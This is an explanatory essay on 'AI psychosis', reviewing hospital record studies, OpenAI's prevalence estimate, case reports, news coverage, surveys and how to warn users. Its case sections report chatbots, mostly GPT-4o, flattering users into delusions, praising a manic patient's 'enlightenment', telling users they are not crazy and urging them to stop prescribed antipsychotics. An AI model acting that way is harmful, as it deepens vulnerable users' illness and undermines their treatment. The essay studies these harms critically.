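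Researchers can also test chatbots without patients. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave psychotic prompts to three versions of ChatGPT. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers, although GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people use (*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, JAMA Network). These failures do not depend on what the public has heard about AI psychosis.

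### Danish cases from before the label

Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of 53,974 patients who had used the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services since September 2022. They searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated with ChatGPT. The records end on 12 June 2025, before "ChatGPT psychosis" appeared in a headline later that month.

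The researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Less attention goes to the 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

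The label cannot have caused the 11 cases of delusion, because it was not yet in circulation. News stories are also an unlikely cause, since the Rolling Stone article came out less than six weeks before the records end. However, the notes do not establish that the chatbot caused the delusions, because they cannot show what would have happened without it.

Entries about possible harm became more frequent during the study. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness of chatbots among the staff who write the notes. He welcomes that awareness because he believes the records reveal only "the tip of the iceberg". Østergaard had raised the possibility of such cases in 2023 and works at the university hospital in the same region, so some local staff may have been watching for them unusually early.

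The 11 Danish patients with delusions make up 0.02% of those in the study, close to the 0.013% at Vanderbilt. The similarity means little because the teams used different search terms and definitions, and neither hospital system had asked all its patients about chatbots.

### OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%

OpenAI published the most often quoted figure in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the estimate amounts to about 560,000 people a week.

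The company based this figure on signs of psychosis or mania in what people typed to ChatGPT that week, without interviewing or diagnosing anyone. The figure is sometimes mistaken for the number of people with AI psychosis, but it also includes people with mania alone and people who were already ill for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI also warns that its system can't catch enough real cases without raising some false alarms. These can easily outnumber the real cases, as they can among self-diagnoses after an awareness campaign. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 in every million users are having such an emergency. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 180 people correctly and about 500 incorrectly. Those 680 people would be about 0.07% of users, but only about a quarter of them would be ill. The estimate could also be too low, because some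 people with psychosis never mention their beliefs to a chatbot.

Still, unlike hospital records, this kind of count doesn't depend on whether someone sees a doctor or whether the doctor asks about chatbots. If OpenAI applied the same detector every month and published the results, researchers could see whether the signs became more common after a burst of news. But the company says its methods will change, so later figures may not be comparable. News coverage could also affect the count directly, if worried users start asking ChatGPT whether they are becoming psychotic.

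### Why the recorded cases came late

At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The release came about 17 months into the 40-month study, so about 16 cases would have followed it if cases had been spread evenly. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But chatbots, their users, the news and doctors' habits all changed during the same two years.

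Bergson and colleagues point to GPT-4o's well-documented sycophancy. This fits the donated logs, in which 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was also extremely popular, so it would account for many cases even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. A better test would compare cases per user across models. GPT-5 might provide another test, because clinicians working with OpenAI judged that an updated version of it gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in 677 difficult mental health conversations. If sycophantic answers were causing the cases, the number per user should have fallen once people switched to the updated version, provided that doctors did not also become better at spotting cases.

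Growth in the number of users could produce a rise in cases even if the chatbots stayed the same. If one heavy user in 50,000 becomes deluded each year, ten times as many heavy users will produce ten times as many cases. People may also be using chatbots for more sensitive conversations. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports survey estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use them for mental health, although some of those surveys asked only people who already used chatbots.

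Press stories about delusional users began in May 2025, a year after GPT-4o came out. They cannot explain the four Vanderbilt cases that predate GPT-4o, and they are unlikely to explain the Danish cases. They could have contributed to cases in the last year of the Vanderbilt study. To find out, researchers would need to compare the months before and after May 2025. Splitting the cases at May 2024 tests the effect of GPT-4o's release instead.

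The remaining explanation is that doctors became more likely to ask. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues called for doctors to ask routinely, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, and Sheffield and Østergaard have given similar advice. The advice is good, but following it will make the figures harder to interpret.

Suppose that a health service has 100 true cases a year and doctors record 10% of them, so the official count is 10. If news coverage then prompts more doctors to ask about chatbots, and they start to record 40%, the count quadruples to 40 even though no more people have fallen ill.

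If the same coverage also led people to use chatbots more carefully, and the number of true cases fell by half to 50, doctors would record 20 cases, twice as many as before.

Hospitals could measure how many cases their ordinary notes miss. For one month each year, they could ask every patient with psychosis the same questions about chatbots, then check how many of the cases they find also appear in the notes. If they found 20 cases and the notes mentioned five, the recording rate would be 25%. Researchers could then use each year's rate to adjust the routine counts.

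Doctors may also record harmful chatbot use more often than harmless use. A psychiatrist has much more reason to note that a patient thinks ChatGPT is God than that a patient asks it for recipes. Of the 45 Vanderbilt patients with psychosis and recorded chatbot use, the raters linked the psychosis to the chatbot in 28, or 62%, but the share among all chatbot users with psychosis may be lower. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even when doctors know a patient uses a chatbot, they may not know what the patient has told it.

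### Had any of the patients heard of AI psychosis?

If the label could make people ill, there should be patients who knew it before their symptoms began. No known case report describes one.

The nearest example is a London case described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). A man in his thirties became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to GPT-4o, which told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, the chatbot replied that it usually involves a loss of insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. During his recovery, he called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

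His phrase is close to the popular label, but he used it after the event, and AI was only one of the four things he named. By then the hospital had restricted his access to ChatGPT and taught him about the limits of its health advice, so the idea may have come from the staff. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness.

Even while he was severely ill, the man in the exchange about mania wondered what mania was and why he was in hospital. He asked the chatbot, and its answers gave him reasons to dismiss the doctors. Someone who learned of AI psychosis from a public warning might also ask a chatbot about it and get reasons to dismiss the warning.

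*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. After he started treatment for his delusions, he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his medication. He improved over about three months, after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut down on the chatbot. Nothing in the report suggests that he knew the label.

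The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that the label is harmless. Doctors seldom ask what a patient had read about an illness before developing it, and few people could have known this label before the summer of 2025. Psychiatrists could start asking patients whether they had heard the label and, if so, where and when they first heard it.

At least one patient relapsed even though she had worked with language models and understood how they functioned. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes her case. The 26-year-old medical professional had gone 36 hours without sleep, while taking prescribed stimulants, when she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot first warned that it could not replace him, but later told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". She went into hospital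 within hours. Her delusions disappeared with treatment, but three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulants and lost sleep again, she once more believed she was in contact with her brother.

By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second delusion arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that the chatbot's part may therefore have been coincidental, and that some of the news coverage might reflect a moral panic. But after reading her conversations from before the first admission, they concluded that the chatbot had helped the delusion to form. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, by López González, reports psychiatrists' hope that logs like hers may help to settle how often this happens. She had a first episode despite her technical knowledge, and that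 experience did not prevent a second. A warning that only explains how chatbots work may therefore do little for someone who has stopped sleeping.

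## News coverage and surveys: what people are told and how they take it

Few people will read an explanation of how chatbots produce their replies. Most people learn about AI psychosis from news stories, many of them about someone who died.

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for reports of psychiatric crises linked to chatbots. They found 71 articles in English and French, covering 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 were about a suicide and 12 about a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

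These figures count articles, not people, so a death that five newspapers covered counts five times. Three of the six search queries also contained the word "suicide", which must have brought in more stories about suicide. The search went back to November 2022, but the earliest article it found dates from 16 September 2025, so the sample leaves out the stories that made the label famous that summer. The sample covers a period when families were suing AI companies, and 42 of the articles mention a lawsuit.

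Chung and colleagues judged 29 of the 71 headlines alarmist and classed another 8 as "moral panic". Only 16 were neutral. The articles were more careful than the researchers had expected. Journalists described the chatbot's role as "alleged" in 33 of 61 articles and wrote that it had "caused" the harm in only 5. Lawsuits may explain some of this caution, since "alleged" is the normal word for a claim not yet tested in court. But people who read only the headlines would miss it.

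Readers also learned little about other possible causes. In 38 articles the person's psychiatric history was missing or unclear, and only 4 of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation. Chat logs or screenshots were usually the main evidence (34 of 61), and a medical or police document was the main evidence in only one. Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but a family or its lawyer may have chosen which pages to release.

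Of the 60 articles that could be coded for calls for regulation, 51 included them. Only 18 of the 71 articles gave a helpline or similar resource. That is a serious omission because so many of the articles were about suicide, where imitation is a known danger.

### How the news differs from other records

Psychiatric services see fewer deaths and more delusions than appear in news coverage. In the Danish records, delusions were the most common problem linked to chatbots. Some patients had used chatbots constructively, and such people rarely make the news. But hospital records are a poor check on reports of suicide, because they omit people who die without ever seeing a psychiatrist. The Vanderbilt search looked only for psychosis.

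Accounts from users and families fill part of this gap. The Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, collected them through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Four of the accounts (2%) described a suicide. Thirteen (7%) were about someone under 18, compared with 21 of the 57 news articles that gave an age (37%). Less newsworthy harms were more common, with more than half of the accounts mentioning social isolation, a third a broken relationship and a sixth a lost job.

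Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, whereas only 12 of the 71 news articles clearly reported a psychiatric history. It is impossible to tell whether the people in the news were healthier beforehand, because some articles left their psychiatric history unclear.

The Human Line accounts have their own bias because only people who believed a chatbot had done harm had reason to fill in the form. The form for relatives also included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, and checkboxes for "psychosis" and "delusions". Nobody checked the accounts against medical records.

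Among the 86 accounts that dated the harm, most put its start between April and September 2025. Several explanations roughly fit this timing. Press coverage, which began in May, could have been making people ill. Changes to the product could also have caused harm. In April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and the same month it gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. The number of users was growing too, and the form opened in August, when people who had just been through a crisis were perhaps the most likely to find it.

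### Surveys of users, readers and specialists

A better way to study the effects of coverage would be to compare people who followed it with similar people who did not. The three surveys most relevant to AI psychosis did not do this, but they do show who uses chatbots most heavily, how readily people apply the label to others, and what specialists think of it.

Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, when the label was only a few weeks old. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 952 responses. On a screening questionnaire, 28% scored at elevated risk of psychosis. A high score means a clinician should assess the person further, and many people with high scores will never develop a psychotic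 illness.

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who used it did so more heavily. Of these users, 22% talked to a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of users at low risk (odds ratio 2.56, 95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.83). Nearly half regarded AI as a therapist, compared with 22% of the low-risk group.

They were also more likely to agree with statements that resembled delusions. For example, 28% agreed that AI can reveal "the truth that I am a special, unique, or powerful person", compared with 9% of low-risk users. But the low-risk group was much larger, so it still accounted for 53 of the 121 people who agreed. A warning that treated this belief as a sign of AI psychosis would therefore alarm many people whose screening scores were low. Some of the other statements, such as the claim that powerful people are using AI to control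 the world, are closer to political opinions.

Buck and Maheux surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether heavy use leads to odd beliefs or the reverse. People who tend to agree with strange statements would also score highly on both questionnaires. Still, the survey would be a useful baseline. Researchers could repeat it and also ask what people had read about AI psychosis, to see whether such beliefs had become more common among those who had followed the news.

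Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to estimate how common the condition is. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes how Alexander invited the blog's readers to take a survey without telling them the subject. It asked whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. The 4,156 people who took part reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each had about 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, which gives

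4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

623,400 ÷ 77 ≈ 8,100 people for each case.

Alexander thought chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this figure as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000. But ChatGPT came out in 2022, and if some of the cases were older, the yearly rate would be lower.

To test the method, Alexander also asked how many of the same contacts had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This suggests that 150 was a sensible guess at the number of contacts, but it doesn't show that people can recognise psychosis in a friend. People know their friends' names, but they may not notice a delusion, and someone who has just read about AI psychosis may mistake a harmless new obsession for one.

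Alexander then read the descriptions that respondents gave of their cases, 66 of which were clear enough to classify.

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness that began before the person used AI | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor; strange ideas but a mostly normal life | 16 |
| No known risk factor; apparently full psychosis | 6 |
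| Not psychosis, for example a romance with a chatbot | 6 |

Only the six people with apparently full psychosis and no known risk factor met Alexander's strict definition. They were a tenth of the 60 cases left after removing those that were not psychosis, so the strict estimate is one in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third of that to twice as large by chance alone. A friend may also not know about someone's earlier illness. Alexander offers his estimates only as a guide to the order of magnitude, and they are reasonable for that purpose. The looser estimate is close to Vanderbilt's one in 7,700 only by coincidence, because Vanderbilt's figure was a share of psychiatric patients over 40 months.

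The Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members about AI psychosis in January and February 2026. According to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, 97 people responded, though the tables include only 95. About 62% chose "misleading, but concerning" to describe AI psychosis, 20% chose "concerning" and 9% chose "overblown". People who join a society for digital psychiatry probably like technology more than most clinicians do, and more respondents were optimistic about AI's benefits for mental health (38) than worried about its risks (16).

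The survey asked about the phenomenon "in popular discourse" and did not mention diagnosis, so it doesn't support the society's summary that most experts reject AI psychosis as a diagnostic category, though many may. The survey also asked whether members had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced, and a third said yes. The summary describes the same third as having met someone who uses AI for mental health. Asking a chatbot for help with anxiety is very different from becoming deluded because of one, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many clinicians have seen AI-associated delusions.

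### One name for delusions, romances and long hours of coding

A third of the cases Alexander classified (22 of 66) involved no clear psychosis. These people had fallen in love with a chatbot, become obsessed with crystals or taken up eccentric mathematics. Their friends, who read a psychiatrist's blog, still counted them as cases of AI psychosis.

Other people have stretched the term further, perhaps even to mania without psychosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, by the philosophers Kasper Møller Nielsen and Lucy Osler, includes two teenagers' suicides among the best-known cases that people call AI psychosis, without describing a delusion in either. It also criticises a 2025 paper by Au Yeung and others that defined the term as any psychological or psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after intense or prolonged use of AI. Under that definition, someone with an anxiety disorder who worries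 more and sleeps worse after long chatbot sessions has AI psychosis, even if they know that they are anxious.

Programmers use the word "psychosis" even more loosely. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described being in a state of "psychosis" over AI agents that write software. Fortune (2026) reports that he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it, and had hardly typed a line since December. Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026) compares the effect of these tools on some developers to addiction. Neither account suggests that Karpathy had lost touch with reality.

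This is concept creep, and it could help or hinder recognition. Jokes about AI psychosis might make the term less frightening, so a worried user finds it easier to mention. But if a man's colleagues all say they have AI psychosis because they stayed up coding, his wife may not take it seriously when he stays up because he believes the chatbot has chosen him.

The effect on counting is easier to predict. Anyone who counts cases by asking the public or searching for the phrase online will include lovers and programmers as well as people with delusions. A name centred on psychosis can also hide other harms, because a search for psychosis alone will miss them. Au Yeung and colleagues give the example of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may repeatedly ask a chatbot for reassurance.

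Even clinicians who apply the narrow meaning often disagree. When pairs of clinicians read the Human Line accounts, they agreed in 71% of cases on whether delusions were present. Their kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After a third clinician settled the disagreements, they found delusions clearly present in 102 of the 185 accounts. Many accounts were too short to show how firmly the person held a belief, or whether they had ever doubted it.

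Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had such experiences to agree on a working definition through a formal process. A shared definition would let researchers compare counts from year to year, though it would not make the short accounts any clearer.

### Recognising yourself in a news story

In the summer of 2025, a man in upstate New York who goes by James, his middle name, believed that ChatGPT was alive. He had spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI and was keeping the plan secret from the company. Then he came across a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto father whose question about pi had led to a delusion.

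Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that James was a few paragraphs into an article he was reading when he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." He sent the article to friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone, and they were sympathetic. It also mentioned a support group that Brooks had helped found, which James soon joined.

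This is the best evidence so far that coverage can help someone in the middle of an episode. It suggests that people who believe a chatbot is conscious can sometimes recognise themselves in a description while they still hold the belief. However, James gave up his belief after reading a newspaper article, which someone with a true delusion would not do, so he may never have been as ill as the patients at Vanderbilt. We also can't know how many people read the same article and kept believing, because they had no reason to join a support group or talk to a reporter.

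Besides giving James a name for his experience, the article described another man's experience in enough detail for him to see the resemblance, and it told him where to find help. Brooks, by contrast, had stopped believing ChatGPT's claims after the authorities he tried to warn did not respond and Google's chatbot Gemini eventually told him the claims were impossible. Discovering the truth was itself dangerous, as it left Brooks ashamed and embarrassed, with suicidal thoughts.

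The support group is part of the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, started the project after a relative who believed ChatGPT was sentient spent three weeks in hospital against their will. Brisson looked for similar stories on Reddit and wrote to about 25 people in the first week. Around ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospital stays. Membership has since grown from a handful to around 200, according to Michigan Public, or around 400, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

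The group's members talk in text channels and weekly calls, but it does not offer therapy. Members disagree with one another, which James valued because ChatGPT hardly ever disagreed with him. When someone who has only recently recovered still speaks of their chatbot with reverence, it can upset people who feel they have lost a husband or wife to one. But James thinks hearing from those relatives can show the person where they are heading if they don't stop. In Futurism's *Reality Check*, moderators and members say the group has kept several users who were close to a breakdown from having one, though nobody has tested that claim.

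Families benefit too. Marie, whose mother has become close to a chatbot, said she no longer worries about wearing out her friends and husband with the subject now that she has the group to talk to. Relatives also notice things that users miss. In the Human Line accounts, relatives reported a loss of insight more often than users did, by 38 percentage points. This may be partly because relatives write about the most severe cases, but people who lack insight are also unlikely to report it. A name for the condition may give relatives a term to search for, even if it means little to the person who is ill.

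Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that recognising AI psychosis could validate patients' experiences and make doctors and insurers take them more seriously.

The support group also creates a problem for researchers. Its moderators put journalists and researchers in touch with members who want to tell their stories. Many of the people who donated chat logs belonged to a support group, and the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed came through Human Line's website. Brisson co-wrote that analysis. The press stories, chat logs and accounts may therefore describe some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

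### Reasons to keep quiet

A frightening name could also discourage people from seeking help. Nielsen and Osler argue that users who are strongly attached to a chatbot may not talk about it, or ask for help if they need it, because they fear being called psychotic. Family, friends and doctors would then find it harder to notice a problem. Au Yeung and colleagues raise a similar concern and say the term itself is arguably stigmatising.

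Some people already feel ashamed of using AI for support. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) examines online posts by people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who turned to chatbots. It has separate categories for people who feared or had met with disapproval of their AI use and people who were ashamed of it themselves. One person wrote that seeing others rejected for supporting AI had left them suicidal and unable to sleep. Both categories cover stigma about using AI in general, which predates the term "AI psychosis", so the posts do not show that the term made the stigma worse.

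Even people who speak publicly hide their identities. James feared trouble at work. Another moderator, Dex, whose marriage ended after his wife began to communicate with what she believed were spirits through ChatGPT, gave only the name he uses in the group because of the divorce. If people who have found support and agreed to talk to a reporter are this careful, others probably say nothing.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Interviews with members of a support group are bound to make publicity look helpful, because they leave out people who kept quiet out of shame. The two effects may also occur in different people. Publicity could prompt more relatives to call while making users more secretive. A clinic would then see more patients but learn less from each about their chatbot conversations.

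Members of the support group often say "spirals" instead of "psychosis". The word may carry less shame because it describes something that happened to a person rather than a kind of person. It is also vague enough to cover almost any bad experience with a chatbot. Members may not have coined it, since journalists were already writing about ChatGPT users "spiraling" in June 2025.

### Whether to keep the name

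Nielsen and Osler's main objection to "AI psychosis" is that it groups patients by what their delusions are about. They draw on the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, who distinguished the form of an experience from its content. A person can see, imagine, remember or hallucinate a white mouse, and the content is the same each time but the form is different. Similarly, people with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, yet they need different treatment. Doctors who classified them all as having "neighbour psychosis" would learn very little about how to help them. Nielsen and Osler think "AI psychosis" has the same fault.

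This objection is convincing for patients whose delusions merely feature AI. It is weaker for patients whose chatbot helped build the delusion, because the conversations may have kept it going whatever the underlying illness. Stopping those conversations could be part of treatment for all of these patients. "AI-induced psychosis" would describe this group better, but Nielsen and Osler compare that term to "job loss psychosis" and reject it too, because it asserts a cause that nobody has established.

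Nielsen and Osler also worry that the name makes ordinary behaviour look like illness. Companies design chatbots to be warm, attentive and agreeable, so it is unsurprising that some users fall in love with them. Nobody calls a filmgoer ill for crying when a character dies, since the film was made to have that effect. They accept that such attachments can be harmful, but think someone can have one, or hold an odd belief, and still live in the same reality as everyone else.

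They argue against the name but also give a reason to keep it. A striking term attracts attention, which may be one of the few ways to hold AI companies to account where there is little regulation. "AI-associated delusions" is more accurate but would make a less striking headline.

Nielsen and Osler's own example shows the limits of this pressure. After public complaints about sycophancy, OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable than its predecessor. Many users found it cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again. Nielsen and Osler conclude that a company can ignore even a term like AI-induced psychosis if flattery keeps customers.

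It is also unclear how much the name adds to the pressure on companies. The attorneys general barely used it in their letter to the companies, and the articles that Chung and colleagues collected are largely about suicides and lawsuits, which would have drawn attention under any name. Campaigners might therefore lose less than they fear by using a more accurate term. But the popular name is now so well known that researchers could not easily replace it, and a family searching online for help will probably type "AI psychosis".

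### Does the coverage shape the experience?

The psychiatrist and neuroscientist Michael Halassa thinks that news coverage does change the condition it describes. In the essay *AI Psychosis? Not So Fast*, he objects to headlines in which chatbots "manipulate" users or "prey" on them, and argues that chatbots amplify patterns of thought that are already there. Under the heading "The Contagion Effect", he claims that stories presenting AI as dangerous influence both how people experience their conversations with it and how they explain their distress afterwards. He suggests that some people may unconsciously adopt the role of "AI victim", because they find it easier to accept that a machine manipulated them than that they have a vulnerability of their own.

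Halassa offers no data for either claim. The claim about explanations is more plausible, since the experiments on self-diagnosis show that people readily adopt explanations they are given. James did something similar when he read about Brooks and reinterpreted his secret mission as something that had happened to him. But he had bought the computer before he read the article, so the coverage changed his explanation of the episode and did not cause it. His new explanation was also closer to the truth.

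The claim about the experience itself is harder to assess, but it could be true in one way. A headline about a chatbot that preys on people implies that the chatbot has a mind and intentions. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the Human Line accounts with clear delusions, appearing in 47 of 102. Someone who already suspects that ChatGPT is alive could find support for the idea in a story meant as a warning. Halassa criticises the technology industry for a similar confusion, calling AI a tool while discussing its "behavior" as if it were a conscious agent.

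One reader who agreed with most of the essay replied that sycophancy is still a real problem, and that people cling to the more sycophantic models when companies replace them. Talk of contagion can therefore excuse a faulty product. Halassa does not use it that way, and says the distress is real and needs study.

The two explanations are compatible, because a chatbot can flatter someone into a delusion and a newspaper can then influence how that person describes it. But a company defending a lawsuit now has a financial reason to blame the coverage or the user's psychiatric history, and a family suing it has a financial reason to leave that history out. The complete chat log, including the parts neither side has quoted, is better evidence than either account.

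## How to warn people without adding to the harm

A complete chat log can show what went wrong only afterwards, and users have a right to know about a risk before they take it. Chatbots flatter people, the companies know it, and some people have come to serious harm during long conversations with them. A company or health department that kept quiet for fear of a nocebo effect would be deciding what adults may know about a product they use every day. Silence would also not prevent the effect, because newspapers have already reported the risk.

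Chatbot users could lose a great deal by never hearing about the supposed danger, unlike people who live near wind farms, so the question is how to warn them.

### What doctors tell patients about side effects

Doctors have faced a similar problem for decades. Patients need to know a treatment's side effects to give informed consent, but hearing about side effects causes some of them.

In a 1980s trial of drugs for unstable angina, the consent forms at two of three centres mentioned stomach upsets. Myers, Cairns and Singer reported in 1987 that patients at those two centres were about six times as likely to drop out because of minor stomach symptoms. The centres may have differed in other ways, but an Italian team led by Nicola Mondaini later ran a randomised test. All the men took finasteride for an enlarged prostate, and doctors told only half of them that it could occasionally cause sexual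 problems. Over the next year, 44% of the men who were told reported such problems, compared with 15% of the others. Some of the difference may come from men who would have been too embarrassed to mention problems without the warning.

Rebecca Wells and Ted Kaptchuk proposed in 2012 that doctors tailor what they disclose to the drug, the illness and the patient. A doctor would always mention dangerous side effects, but might leave out vague ones, such as tiredness, for a patient likely to develop them through worry. In the same year Winfried Häuser and colleagues suggested asking patients' permission not to tell them about certain side effects. They also recommended stressing how many people tolerate a treatment well. "Ninety-five in a hundred people have no headache" contains the same information as "five in a hundred get a headache", and may cause fewer headaches.

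The usual objection to tailoring is that it is paternalistic, since it relies on a doctor's guess about who is too suggestible to hear the truth. A patient who later learns that information was withheld may stop trusting the doctor, and one who has a real reaction to the drug may not realise the drug caused it. Asking permission avoids most of these problems, but it is hard for patients to give meaningful permission without knowing roughly what they have agreed not to hear. Reframing keeps all the facts, but it can steer patients if the reassuring number is so prominent that they don't notice the other one.

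Reframing is more useful to chatbot users than selective disclosure, which has little to offer them. A reframed warning can give every important fact and still say that most users never have this problem. Even defenders of selective disclosure would withhold only minor side effects, and a delusion that ends in hospital is not minor. A chatbot company that left out a risk would also be concealing a fault in its own product, whereas a doctor who leaves something out is usually trying to help the patient.

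### Numbers, behaviour and a next step

Vague words can frighten people more than numbers do. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told patients taking statins about possible side effects, either in words or in figures. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put their own chance of it at 34% on average. Those who read the actual figure of 2.5% put it at 8%.

"Some users have developed delusions" also leaves readers to guess how many, and nobody has a good number to give them. OpenAI's estimate is 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people. Au Yeung and colleagues give both figures, which is sensible because the percentage sounds small and the head count sounds enormous. But the estimate does not separate AI-associated delusions from other psychosis or from mania. The least bad candidate is Scott Alexander's estimate of one person in 10,000 a year. Anyone who uses it should add that it comes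 from an informal survey of a blog's readers, and that Alexander's own stricter definition gave a figure ten times lower.

Warnings are easier to accept when they describe behaviour. Someone who is certain that a chatbot has revealed the truth will not accept being called deluded, but may admit to having been awake for three nights. Relatives can see behaviour too. The Association of Health Care Journalists uses the popular label "AI psychosis" in its glossary, but a flatmate could notice several of the signs it lists, such as not eating, missing work and losing touch with people. Olisaeloka and colleagues want families to learn similar signs, including withdrawal and changes in mood.

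Nobody has tested how well these signs identify people who are becoming deluded. Lost sleep is especially problematic because many healthy people sleep badly, and a frightening warning could keep an anxious reader awake. A better question is whether someone has hardly slept for several nights but still feels full of energy, which suggests mania more than worry. Secrecy about a plan made with a chatbot and stopping medication on the chatbot's advice are probably rarer, so they should cause fewer false alarms.

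Writers can also limit a warning to people who show two signs together. If 100,000 of a million users were short of sleep, and one in fifty of those was also hiding a plan, the warning would describe 2,000 people. But it would miss users who are becoming ill and have only one sign.

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger, suggests that warnings should tell people what to do. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals generally worked, and worked better when they told people what to do and that they could do it. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, but they measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so a message that persuaded people to see a doctor and also gave them headaches would have counted as a success.

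A warning must give a next step that a frightened person can take at two in the morning. In Stavanger, people could call a team of psychosis specialists, and calls fell when the advertising stopped. Few places have such a team, let alone one for delusions involving chatbots. A general crisis line is the realistic substitute, although many people wouldn't recognize a crisis in a caller who feels wonderful and believes they have made a great discovery.

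Including stories of recovery has some support from suicide research and from the experiment in which people read that symptoms can change. Anyone writing a warning about AI-associated delusions can honestly say that people have recovered, but not that most do, because there is no reliable figure for the recovery rate.

### Explaining the nocebo effect in a sentence

Sandra and colleagues in Toronto largely prevented false self-diagnosis with ten minutes of teaching about the nocebo effect and a short writing exercise. They combined an explanation of expectations, an everyday example and a new way of thinking about distress, and cannot tell which of these was effective. A warning on a screen has room for perhaps one sentence, so it might leave out the part that works.

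One suggestion is to adapt nocebo education for conversational chatbots. A chatbot could explain more than a short notice can, including to a worried user that being tired and distracted is common. But it might give the same explanation to someone who is becoming manic and would be glad to hear it. The trial did not measure whether people sought help, so nobody knows whether nocebo education would discourage those who need it. Until that is known, any such explanation should state when it doesn't apply, such as after several nights without sleep or when a relative is alarmed.

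### Everyone, or only the people at risk?

A warning for people at higher risk should cause fewer false alarms for each case it prevents. If one group is ten times as likely as average to become deluded, and its members respond to the warning as everyone else does, warning that group will cause about a tenth as many false alarms per prevented case.

Psychiatric services could reach some of these people cheaply. Au Yeung and colleagues propose written materials about uncontrolled chatbot use for patients and their families. A clinician who hands over a leaflet can answer questions about it, and can drop the subject if it upsets the patient, as Wells and Kaptchuk would want. The leaflet will also reach parents and partners, who may be the ones to phone for help.

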